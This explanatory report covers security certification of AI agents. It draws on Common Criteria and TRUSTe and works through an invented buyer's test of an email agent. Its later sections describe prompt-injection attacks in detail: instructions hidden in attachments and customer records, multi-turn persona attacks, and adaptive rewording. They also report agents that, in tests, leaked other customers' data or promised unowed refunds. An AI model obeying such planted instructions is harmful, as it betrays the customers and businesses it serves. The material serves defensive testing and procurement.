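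Independent testing can prevent sellers from choosing which results buyers see. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, reports results for models whether or not their developers would have published them. No comparable source covers the finished products of the four certified vendors, partly because an outsider would need access to each product and permission to attack it.

### What vendors can safely publish

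Vendors have some good reasons to keep test records confidential. Someone could reuse the text of a successful attack, and it may also work on other companies' products, since attacks in the Arena often transferred between models. A repair at one vendor doesn't protect another vendor's customers. Details of a filter's thresholds help an adaptive attacker find wording that passes it. Publishing the test set would also spoil it for later tests, and the logs of an attack on a real installation may contain customers' data.

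These reasons apply to the content of attacks and defences, but much less to the results. An attacker who reads that 40 of 100 attachment attacks succeeded still has to write one that works.

The accountant's employer gains more from the figure than an attacker does. The employer can stop the assistant from reading attachments until the vendor has repaired the weakness, while an attacker can easily try several channels without the figure, and may be able to buy the product and practise on it. The vendor could correctly object that the figure helps attackers choose a channel, and this objection has some force when a weakness is severe and still open. A reasonable compromise is to tell existing customers at once and delay publication for a fixed period, as software companies commonly do with other security flaws. A developer can also publish high success rates by setting without printing the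 attacks that produced them, as Anthropic does in its cards.

The following division would protect most of what needs protection.

| Publish openly | Share with customers in confidence | Restrict to testers and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Product version, test dates and version of the standard | Full list of tools, permissions and settings | Exact text of successful attacks |
| Attempts and successes for each attack family, before and after repairs | General description of the techniques that succeeded | Attacks held back for future tests |
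| Families that the testers left out | Serious weaknesses that remain open, and ways to limit them | Filter thresholds and detection rules |
| Which safeguards were on, and who ran the attacks | Dates and owners of planned repairs | Logs that contain other customers' data |

The vendor could combine very small groups in the public table, as long as it says so and gives customers the details. For example, if the testers made only two attacks through calendar invitations and both succeeded, a separate public figure could reveal a specific flaw. But the vendor should not use this exception to merge 100 attachment attacks into 1,900 direct ones.

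Vendors also have commercial reasons for silence, which deserve less sympathy from buyers. A high attack success rate may reduce sales or encourage a lawsuit. A fairer concern is that the vendor with the most skilled testers will probably report the worst figures, which competitors can quote while publishing none of their own. No vendor can easily solve this alone, but a scheme owner could by requiring every certified vendor to publish the same table, with the testers' budget and methods beside the results. Vendors would then no longer gain by being the last to disclose, and buyers could compare products that had faced similar attacks.

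## Common Criteria and TRUSTe: what older certificates told buyers

The four certified vendors gave buyers only a vague idea of the products that AIUC had tested. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, addresses this problem by requiring a precise description of the product. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck its customers every year but failed to do so in over 1,000 instances.

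### The security target

Common Criteria dates from the 1990s and is still in use. In May, ISO published the fifth edition of Common Criteria's first part, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

Every Common Criteria evaluation depends on a document called the security target. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a presentation by a testing laboratory, the developer and the evaluator use it to agree on the exact security properties and scope of the evaluation. It identifies the product being evaluated (the "target of evaluation"), including its version, boundaries and configurations. It lists the threats the product can counter and explains why its defences work. It also states assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that the servers are in a locked room. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-1:2023* (2023) groups the threats, the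 assumptions and the organisation's own policies under the heading "security problem definition".

A developer can also claim that its product meets a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as operating systems. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), a number from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. A higher level requires more evidence, deeper analysis and, at the upper levels, resistance to stronger attackers, but it doesn't require more security features.

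### The evaluation of Windows 2000

Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from NIAP, the government partnership that runs the US scheme, identifies the certified versions as Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 and one hotfix, Q326886, on listed types of hardware.

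An appendix to the security target also listed the program files. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* used that list to argue that the Datacenter edition consisted of the same files, apart from a few device drivers. A customer with a copy of each edition could check this claim file by file.

Microsoft paid the laboratory, which belonged to the contractor SAIC. The cover of the *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) shows that SAIC also prepared this scope document for Microsoft. This concentration of roles is milder than AIUC's, because validators from a separate organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, monitored SAIC's work for the government.

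The evaluators set up five kinds of installation, including a stand-alone workstation and a server that managed a network. They ran Microsoft's automated tests on all five and each manual test on one of them. They then wrote their own tests for areas that Microsoft had covered poorly, and concluded that the combined testing addressed all the product's security functions.

Microsoft told customers that the security target, the validation report and the certificate were available on the scheme's website. Part of the laboratory's detailed technical report was proprietary, as was the test plan. Buyers could therefore find out what SAIC had evaluated and what the validators concluded, but they could not check the full test evidence.

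### The non-hostile users in the protection profile

Windows 2000 also met the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency wrote for systems with "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile addresses "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, and the agency stated that it was not meant to protect against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. The profile also assumes that administrators are competent and honest, and that every connected system is under the same management, which was not true for an office that connected its computers to the internet.

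In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the certificate for the conditions in its protection profile. He translated them into everyday English as "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email". METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* repeats the passage for students.

His translation is fair to the profile but somewhat harsh on the evaluation as a whole. The profile names no threats and requires only EAL3, whereas Microsoft chose EAL4 and added functions such as encryption. The certificate database sec-certs' page *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists nine threat labels from the security target, including spoofing and unauthorised access. The validators also wrote that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to get around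 the controls, but they kept the assumptions of a "relatively benign environment", trusted administrators and a single management for the whole network.

### What EAL4 told buyers

A buyer could infer from EAL4 that outside evaluators had studied the design, the development process and the tests, and that in the tested installations, features such as logins and access controls worked as described. The certificate also required a systematic process for repairing flaws.

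The buyer could not infer that Windows 2000 had few flaws or would withstand attacks from the internet. The version of the standard then in force required EAL4 products to resist only attackers with "low attack potential". The buyer also could not rank products by level alone. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) agreed with another mailing-list contributor that the level describes how rigorous the process was, while the profile specifies what the product must do. A firewall with EAL3 and a profile written for hostile outsiders may therefore suit an exposed network better than a firewall with EAL4 and a profile written for friendly outsiders.

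Microsoft's publicity encouraged a broader reading of the certificate. In an interview on the company's website, vice-president Mike Nash claimed "the highest level of security evaluation with the broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system. In its announcement, Microsoft (2002) described SAIC's testing as "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Shapiro argued that evaluators at EAL4 inspect essentially none of the code. Both descriptions look exaggerated, because under ADV_IMP.1, the relevant requirement in the security target, evaluators receive part of the source code to examine.

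Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) said that its Common Criteria certificate made Windows 2000 "securable", not secure. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstate what an assurance level means. Microsoft had published the assumptions behind the evaluation, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" would not have known about them.

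The validation report also has an appendix, which AI schemes could usefully copy, on two requirements of the profile that Windows 2000 did not meet literally. The profile required two ways of selecting events in the security log, and Windows had only one. NIAP decided that the profile was meant to require only one of the two. The profile also required tests of the underlying hardware. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this did not apply because the hardware was part of the evaluated product, and NIAP eventually agreed. Readers may disagree with either decision, but they can see who made it and why. If an auditor decides that a requirement on tool calls does not apply to an email assistant, the buyer should get the same kind of explanation.

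### Fields for describing an AI agent

A security target for an AI agent would need eight fields to describe the product. The table gives sample entries for the accountant's assistant. The attack families need separate fields.

| Field | What the vendor should state | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, its reasoning setting, and any other model that handles some requests | One dated release, extended reasoning off, no second model |
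| Instructions | The version of the system prompt, and whether customers can add to it | System prompt 14; customers cannot add instructions |
| Tools | Every function the model can call, and the version of any outside tool | Search the mailbox, send a message, delete a message; no web access or outside tools |
| Permissions | Whose access rights the agent uses, the limits that ordinary software enforces, and the actions that a person must approve | The accountant's own mailbox; approved recipients only; no approval step |
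| Filters | The version of each filter, what it checks, and whether customers can switch it off | Input filter 3.2 on all incoming text; always on |
| Data sources | Everything that can enter the model's input, and who can write to it | Message bodies, text attachments and calendar invitations from anyone; no memory between sessions |
| Assumptions about users | What the testers took for granted about staff, administrators and outsiders | Staff are honest; an administrator maintains the recipient list; outsiders may be hostile |
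| Changes that end validity | The changes that require a new test, and who must report them | A new model, tool, data source or permission; switching off the recipient list |

A vendor that wants to keep its system prompt secret can still publish a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits a single character. An auditor can then confirm at the next test that the prompt hasn't changed. A customer usually can't, because a hosted assistant's prompt stays on the vendor's servers, whereas the Windows files were on the customer's own computers.

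The assumptions need the most careful reading, because one unrealistic assumption can make the rest of the certificate useless. If the vendor assumed that all incoming messages came from trusted senders, an auditor could pass the assistant without considering the newsletter with the hidden sentence. The customer should be able to make each assumption true. An employer can appoint someone to maintain a list of recipients, but it can't stop strangers from sending email.

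The security target's explanation of why each defence works would also help buyers. For invoice theft through an attachment, the vendor might write that the filter should catch the instruction and that the recipient list blocks the message if the filter fails. The buyer would then know which of the two defences to keep on. The recipient list does not stop a false statement in a summary, so the vendor would have to admit that it relies on the filter and the model there.

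### How often the product changes

The comparison with Windows 2000 is weakest on the last field in the table. The files Microsoft shipped stayed the same on a customer's computer until someone installed an update, but an agent's vendor can replace the model or rewrite the instructions overnight without customers noticing.

Evaluation under Common Criteria was also slow. The standard dated from 1999, but results for operating systems were only becoming available when Microsoft published its *Overview*, which cited "stringent and lengthy testing requirements" as the reason. Developers now release new models every few months, so a three-year evaluation of an agent would probably end long after its model had been replaced.

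Even for Windows, the certificate did not keep up with changes to the product. The sec-certs record lists no maintenance updates, the entries that extend a certificate to a changed version. It gives 7 September 2012 as the end of the certificate's validity, about two years after Microsoft's extended support ended in mid-2010. Long before support ended, customers who wanted to keep the evaluated configuration had to refuse later security fixes, leaving flaws that attackers might know about.

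This choice comes up far more often with agents. Suppose the email assistant's vendor edits the system prompt every week and the certifying body tests once a quarter. Customers will get about 13 versions between tests, and the certifying body will have tested only the first. A certificate for that exact version would be out of date after a week, but a certificate for "the assistant" would also cover about 12 versions that nobody outside the company had tested.

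A list of changes that end a certificate's validity is a compromise between the two. The vendor could make small edits to the prompt as long as the product resisted a fixed set of attacks as well as before, but a new model or tool would suspend the certificate until independent testers had attacked the product again. The buyer would still have to trust the vendor to report the change. AIUC's advice to banks is similar.

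An agent can respond differently to the same attack even if it hasn't changed, unlike an access control, which refuses the same user every time until someone changes it. Buyers therefore learn less from knowing an agent's exact version than they did from knowing the exact version of Windows 2000.

### TRUSTe's seals and Edelman's comparison

TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit. Websites that met its requirements could display its seal, often on the pages where visitors entered personal details. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others.

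Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, used an internet provider's records to identify about half a million of the most popular websites. For these sites, he compared TRUSTe's list of members with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's programs entered a different email address into each form and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed software from the sites on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware.

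| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

If the certified sites had failed at the same rate as the uncertified ones, TRUSTe's members would have included about 23 untrustworthy sites instead of 50. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Edelman also considered whether TRUSTe's members failed more often because they ran more complicated sites, which can fail in more ways. When he compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms, the negative association between certification and trustworthiness was smaller but still statistically significant.

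BBBOnLine, a competing scheme, examined applicants in more detail. Its members did better than average, and Edelman concluded that its seal had some positive value. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only three untrustworthy members and the difference was not statistically significant. His estimate for complicated sites suggests the opposite, though that result was not significant either. BBBOnLine's care also limited its reach. It had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

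Edelman tested sites against SiteAdvisor's measure of trustworthiness, which was broader than TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe's website seal did not restrict spyware or the volume of email, so a site could follow every rule and still fail his test. He argued that the broader measure was appropriate because users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study can show that the seal was a poor guide to safe sites, but not that the sites that failed the test broke TRUSTe's rules.

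TRUSTe objected to the methods of an earlier version of the study. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes errs towards rating sites as untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". It also said that two of the sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme and that a third was on its customer list because of a database error. The last point is a fair defence of TRUSTe's standards, but it also means that the public list was wrong, and anyone who consulted it would have taken that site for a member.

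### Why weak sellers may want a seal most

Adverse selection occurs when the least desirable participants in a market are the most eager to take part and the other side can't identify them. Certification can cause it when a seal is easy to obtain, because an untrustworthy seller may gain many new customers from the seal, while a seller whom customers already trust gains little.

Suppose a seal for email assistants costs $50,000. A well-known vendor with a resistant product expects the seal to bring in only $40,000 of extra profit, so it doesn't apply. An unknown vendor with a weak product expects $200,000 and does. If the scheme would pass either product, only the weak one carries the seal. Under a strict scheme, the unknown vendor might have to spend $300,000 on repairs before it could pass, so it would either stay away or sell a better product. As buyers learned to value the seal, it could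 also become worth applying for to the well-known vendor.

Edelman stated the condition for an informative seal mathematically. If s means that a site has the seal and t that it is trustworthy, seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(s | t) > P(s | not t),

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites.

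Such a seal should eventually lose its value as users learn to ignore it. Edelman suggested that it can survive if users learn slowly, because the good reputation of the first members protects those who join later. His historical figures fit this explanation. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. But he had to judge the older members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

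Payment and enforcement probably made the problem worse. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a post about his study, Edelman noted that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. His paper reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a member to make changes.

This evidence doesn't show that certified AI agents are worse than uncertified ones. AIUC-1 requires test attacks on the product, so a weak vendor should find it harder to pass than it would have under TRUSTe, which relied on companies' own assessments. To compare certified and uncertified agents, researchers would have to run the same attacks on both, which is harder to arrange than visiting public websites.

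### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014. TRUSTe's published rules required its members to recertify every year. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, TRUSTe failed to conduct the annual review in over 1,000 instances from 2006 until January 2013.

The FTC's complaint also alleged that TRUSTe had given other companies the means to deceive consumers about its for-profit status. TRUSTe had required its members to call it an "independent, non-profit organization" in their privacy policies. It became a for-profit company in July 2008 but continued to recertify members that had not changed the wording, and some policies still had it in the autumn of 2013.

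TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from misrepresenting how or how often it evaluates companies, its corporate status and independence, or who takes part in its programmes. TRUSTe also had to pay $200,000 and report in more detail on its children's privacy programme for ten years. The order runs until at least March 2035. Consumer groups challenged the proposed settlement, according to the Center for Digital Democracy, but the commissioners approved it 5–0 (FTC (2015)).

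The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while TRUSTe charged its larger customers up to $7,999 a year, according to Edelman. The certified companies were in the best position to notice that no review had taken place, but they had little reason to complain. Visitors to their websites could hardly have noticed. An FTC attorney quoted by JD Supra said consumers rely on seals because they can't test companies' privacy claims themselves.

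The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised checks and not made them, so the agency did not have to show that any website had misused personal data. A body that promises to attack an AI agent every three months and skips a round could face the same charge, even if the agent is secure. The allegation about model wording matters for badges too. A scheme owner that lets vendors write "independently tested every quarter" should withdraw the phrase from any vendor whose tests have lapsed.

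The case is a limited precedent. It ended in a settlement with one certifier, so no court ruled on the allegations, and it did not decide how broadly a vendor may describe a genuine certificate. But the same law prohibits deceptive practices by vendors, so a vendor that presents a narrow test as proof of general security takes a legal risk.

TRUSTe also had an online verification page. A visitor who clicked on the seal saw the company's name, the type of seal and its validity date. None of these would have revealed a missed review. A registry of AI agents should therefore show the date and scope of the last completed test next to the expiry date.

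## A buyer checks a certificate for an email agent: a worked example

Calder, an invented catering-equipment wholesaler with 80 staff, wants to buy an agent called Tern Reply Plus in mid-November 2026. The agent reads customers' emails, searches the customer records and sends replies. Its vendor, Tern, is also invented, as are all dates and results in this example without a named source. Tern has a current AIUC-1 certificate.

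Calder's main worry is that a stranger will get the agent to reveal another customer's details. The list of approved recipients that protected the accountant's invoices would be little help, because an agent that answers enquiries has to reply to whoever writes to it. The attacker is therefore a legitimate recipient and can receive the stolen data in an ordinary reply.

### Checks that need no cooperation from the vendor

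Calder's IT manager first checks the public register, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry, where Tern has an entry with AIUC's mark. Such entries are optional, so a missing one would have meant little. She also emails AIUC to confirm the certificate. AIUC replies that the certificate runs from 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2027 and that the audit firm was fully accredited when it did the audit.

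The certificate covers "Tern Reply", but Calder's quotation is for "Tern Reply Plus". Tern's public change log lists two relevant changes. On 14 September, Tern moved all its customers to a newer language model. On 12 October, it launched the Plus edition, which can search customer records and send replies without a person's approval. AIUC issued the certificate in March, so it can't have examined either change beforehand. Without a change log, the IT manager could have compared old and new copies of Tern's product pages in a web archive.

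She then looks for known flaws in similar products. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Capsule Security had found a critical injection flaw in Microsoft Copilot Studio, which Microsoft has since repaired. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Capsule also found that text typed into a sales-enquiry form could influence Salesforce's Agentforce, and Salesforce said it had addressed the problem. SiliconANGLE gave no catalogue number for the Salesforce flaw, so a search of the catalogue alone might miss it.

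The Salesforce case matters to Calder because text from the enquiry form on Calder's website goes straight into its customer records. Any outsider can therefore write in records that staff think of as internal. The IT manager adds customer records to the channels she wants Tern's testers to have covered.

New attacks may also have appeared since the tests. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, a free catalogue from a maker of testing software, listed 985 research findings in September. News reports are another source. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) described a July paper in which the planted text imitates facts that an agent trusts, such as an email's sender, instead of giving an order. Tern's testers may have tried something similar before March, but they can't have drawn on that paper. The IT manager adds this attack to her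 questions.

### Documents to request in confidence

Calder signs a confidentiality agreement and asks Tern for five things:

- the full audit report
- the scope statement, with the fields that describe the tested product
- attempts and successes for each attack family
- failures that remain open, with dates for repair
- the results of the latest quarterly retest

The retest matters especially because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out. The same article advises buyers to check whether the vendor also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. Tern doesn't have one, so Calder has less evidence of how Tern decides when a change needs a new test.

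Tern sends everything except the exact text of successful attacks, which it has good reason to withhold. AIUC last tested the product on 24 August, with these results.

| Attack family | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages typed to the agent by a user | 1,250 | 1 |
| Instructions in the body of an email | 600 | 3 |
| Instructions in a PDF attachment | 150 | 6 |
| Instructions in customer records | 0 | Not tested |

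An attack counted as successful if the agent's draft contained a link or promise that the attacker had chosen. The success rate was 0.5 per cent for attacks in message bodies and 4 per cent for attacks in attachments. Tern lists the attachment weakness as open and plans to repair it in January. Until then, Calder can configure the agent's software not to pass attachments to the model.

### Comparing the tested product with the one on offer

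The IT manager compares the August configuration with the one in the quotation and marks each item. If she can't settle an item from Tern's documents, she marks it "unknown" and asks again.

| Item | Tested in August | Offered to Calder | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Earlier release | Newer release, since 14 September | Gap |
| Reasoning setting | Not stated | Off by default | Unknown |
| Instructions | Tern's standard prompt | Standard prompt plus Calder's reply rules | Gap |
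| Tools | Search help articles, draft a reply | The same, plus search customer records and send | Gap |
| Human approval | A person sent every reply | None | Gap |
| Input filter | Version 6, on | Version 6, on | Match |
| Data sources | Emails, attachments, help articles | The same, plus customer records | Gap |
| Length of attack | One message | A correspondence of any length | Gap |

Of these gaps, the new tools matter most because they give the agent something worth stealing and a way to send it out. Calder's reply rules probably make little difference, since they cover greetings and delivery times.

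The reasoning setting can have a large effect on how often a model fails. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reported on Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, failed about half as often in long conversations when reasoning was on. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the rates as 88.3 per cent with reasoning off and 43.5 per cent with it on. The researchers found no such effect reported in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed.

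Optional safeguards can matter as much. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with a feature called Auto Mode switched on, but that attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without it. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. If Tern's result depended on a similar feature, Calder would need to know whether its edition includes it.

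The last gap in the table arises because a customer can answer the agent's replies. Cisco's attackers rephrased refused requests, adopted personas and built up context over several turns. Their success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 per cent for single prompts to 24.7 per cent for conversations, and against Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent. Cisco attacked the models directly, without a product around them, so these rates don't predict how Tern's agent would handle email. They do show that a good result for single messages can't replace a test of whole conversations.

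The next quarterly retest is due by 24 November. Calder asks Tern to submit the Plus edition for it, with record search and automatic sending turned on. This costs Calder nothing, and AIUC's testers are probably more skilled than Calder's own staff. Tern agrees to ask but can't promise a date for the results, so Calder also prepares a small test of its own.

### Permission to attack the product

A trial account doesn't give a customer the right to attack the vendor's service. Many software companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report security flaws and may protect them from legal action if they follow its rules. AI vendors often have no such policy, or an unclear one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36 per cent) had neither a policy nor any other channel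 for reports. Only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks.

Policies that address particular AI flaws also differ in which ones researchers may report. Piao and colleagues found that prompt injection was in scope 71 per cent of the time, but jailbreaking only 27 per cent, so a vendor could reject a valid report by classing the attack as a jailbreak. Flaws defined by their effect on security were in scope 91 per cent of the time. If Calder finds a weakness, it should therefore begin its report with the outcome, for example that the agent emailed one customer's address to another, and then explain the wording that caused it.

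Piao and colleagues classed 115 of the vendors, often makers of generative AI applications, as silent about AI reports. Tern's policy is also silent about them. It invites reports about the company's website and bans automated testing, but doesn't mention the agent. The IT manager doesn't treat this silence as permission to test, so she asks Tern for a short letter that names the trial account, the dates, the types of attack and the maximum number of messages. The letter also confirms that Tern has dealt with any restrictions from the companies that supply its model and host its email.

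### Setting up the test

The trial account contains records for 200 fictitious customers and no real data. Each record includes a code that appears nowhere else. If the agent sends one customer's code to another, the IT manager can find the code in the outgoing mail log and tell which record leaked.

Each trial combines an ordinary job for the agent with a goal for the attacker, a structure researchers also use. *AutoPI* (2026) explains that a program usually decides whether an attack succeeded by checking the tool calls or the state of the simulated environment. Calder counts an attack as successful only if the agent sends a reply that contains another customer's code. If the agent just mentions the hidden instruction in a note to staff, the attack has failed. Calder separately counts searches for the wrong customer, because these show that the model followed the hidden instruction even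 if nothing left the company.

The attack text has to enter where a real outsider could put it. Gray Swan applied this rule when it tested a model for a developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), placing injections only where arbitrary attackers could reasonably reach. Calder sends its test emails from an outside account through its normal spam filter, and enters the text for customer records through a copy of its web form. Pasting the text straight into the database would skip any checks the form makes.

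After every trial, a script restores the records and deletes the correspondence so that one attack doesn't affect later trials. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark, similarly starts each run from a fresh copy of its simulated environment. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that an attacker can affect later runs by planting text in a shared document just once. A customer record has the same weakness, since a note from the web form may sit there for months before the agent opens it.

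### Changing one thing at a time

Calder wants to know whether customer records are a more dangerous channel than email, so it tests the same attack texts in both, with the same model, prompt, tools and customer's request. If the texts differed, the IT manager couldn't tell whether the channel or the wording had caused a difference in the results.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) is an example of this method. The researchers used the same 20 scenarios and the same agent software, and changed only the point in a sequence of tool calls at which the agent encountered the injected text. A program counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target text appeared in the details of an action, such as an email or a deletion.

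With only 20 trials per condition, however, fairly large differences can arise by chance. If 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in one channel and 7 of 20 in another, the rates would be 10 and 35 per cent. Two equally vulnerable channels would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Calder therefore plans 100 trials per channel.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), published on the website eSecurity Planet in October, presents a more ambitious method. It comes from a study of 14 models and uses adaptive attacks while isolating one variable. A buyer who wants to use the study's findings should first check whether the author or a sponsor sells tests or defences. Even an impartial comparison of 14 models would not show how Tern's finished product behaves, so Calder borrows only the idea of isolating a variable.

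An adaptive attacker rewrites the text after each failure, so the wording soon differs between channels. The tester can still compare the channels by giving the attacker the same time and number of attempts in each and looking at the best results. This shows which channel is easier to attack within those limits, but not how well the same text would work in each. Calder uses fixed texts for its main comparison and leaves a day at the end for adaptive attacks.

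### Finding attack texts

The IT manager can use attacks from AgentDojo, the public benchmark of simulated office tasks, instead of inventing 100. Its scenarios include email, so Calder can adapt them fairly easily. Researchers were still using AgentDojo in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Before using any public suite, a buyer should check when its developers last added attacks. One of NIST's main lessons from testing agents was that shared test frameworks need to be continually improved and expanded.

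Several newer projects offer ideas for realistic jobs and goals. AgentCanary tests three attack templates, both with and without ordinary text around them, because the wording and the surrounding text can each affect the result. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks models on long business tasks and uses fixed rules to check whether an attack worked. Alice, a security company, built a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, support tickets and vendor requests. PromptArmor and Alice both have a commercial interest in the results.

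Attacks written for another model may also give too favourable a result. Gray Swan trained the attacking software in the Beam test against Claude models, so the report warns readers to be cautious when comparing different models. Calder therefore checks whether its 100 texts can work at all by running them on Tern's model with a very simple prompt and no filter, and 31 succeed.

Variety matters more than the number of texts. Help Net Security described an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. In a difficult test with 40 new tasks, the model trained on the larger collection fell for as many as 19 attacks, and the other for at most 11. The researchers think repetition was part of the reason. The developers of the tool behind the smaller collection had reported that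 it could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. Calder's IT manager accepts a text only if it uses a different trick from the others or combines tricks in a new way.

### How many trials are enough

A run with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If p is the true rate, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

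(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one attack succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Trials | Upper bound after no successes | Upper bound after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
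| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A buyer who wants to claim that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs 300 trials without a successful attack. The claim applies only to attacks like those in the test, against the same configuration. If Calder divided 300 trials equally among three channels, each would get only 100, and Calder could claim only a rate below 3 per cent for a channel with no successful attacks.

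The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so 300 emails that merely reword 20 attacks may support a much weaker claim.

### What Calder finds

The test takes three days, mostly because the IT manager has to write the script that restores the records. She uses the same 100 texts in each channel.

| Position of the attack text | Trials | Replies with another customer's code | What the result supports |
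|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an email | 100 | 0 | A rate below about 3% |
| PDF attachment | 100 | 1 | A rate below about 4.7% |
| Notes in a customer record | 100 | 9 | A rate of roughly 4 to 16% |

The difference between 0 and 9 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tern's engineers find the cause within a day. Their input filter checks each email and attachment, but the text of customer records reaches the model unfiltered.

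Tern offers to extend the filter, but the IT manager prefers to start with a setting that limits the search tool. When it is on, ordinary software takes the sender's address from the mail system and returns only the record for that address. This follows advice from Rittenhouse and Johnson, reported by Help Net Security, to limit each query to the user's own permissions.

She changes only this setting and repeats the 100 trials with record notes. The model tries to look up another customer's record 11 times, the search tool returns nothing, and no code leaves the company. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 100 trials supports only a leak rate below 3 per cent. But the search limit is a fixed rule, so she can learn more by testing unusual cases directly, such as two customers who share an address, or a message with a forged sender. The forged message shows that the mail system has to authenticate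 senders, because the rule would otherwise give an impostor the real customer's record.

On the last day, two employees play dishonest customers and argue with the agent over several messages. In 1 of 12 conversations, they persuade it to promise a refund that Calder doesn't owe. The limit on record search can't prevent this, because the attack doesn't need another customer's data. Even if all 12 attempts had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would have been more than 20 per cent, so the exercise could reveal a weakness but couldn't rule one out.

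### Contract terms

Calder's evidence will go out of date as soon as Tern changes the product, so the most useful term is notice of changes. Calder asks for ten working days' notice before Tern introduces a new model, tool, data source or default permission, or weakens a safeguard. It also asks that new tools stay off until Calder switches them on. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports the security company Zenity's observation that vendors often relax restrictions under competitive pressure, which is a reason to include safeguards. Tern objects that it can't wait ten days to repair a dangerous flaw. The objection is reasonable, so they agree that Tern may make urgent repairs at once and report them the next day.

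Tern will also send the results of each quarterly retest, with the version tested and the number of attempts and successes for each attack family. If the success rate in any family rises by more than three percentage points, Calder may switch off automatic sending and pay a lower fee until Tern has repaired the product. Calder adapted this threshold from Cisco, which recommended that model developers hold back a new model for further review if its failure rate against the most effective attack techniques rises by more than three points, according to SC Media. Because 3 extra successes in 100 attempts could easily be chance, the contract requires at least 300 attempts in each family.

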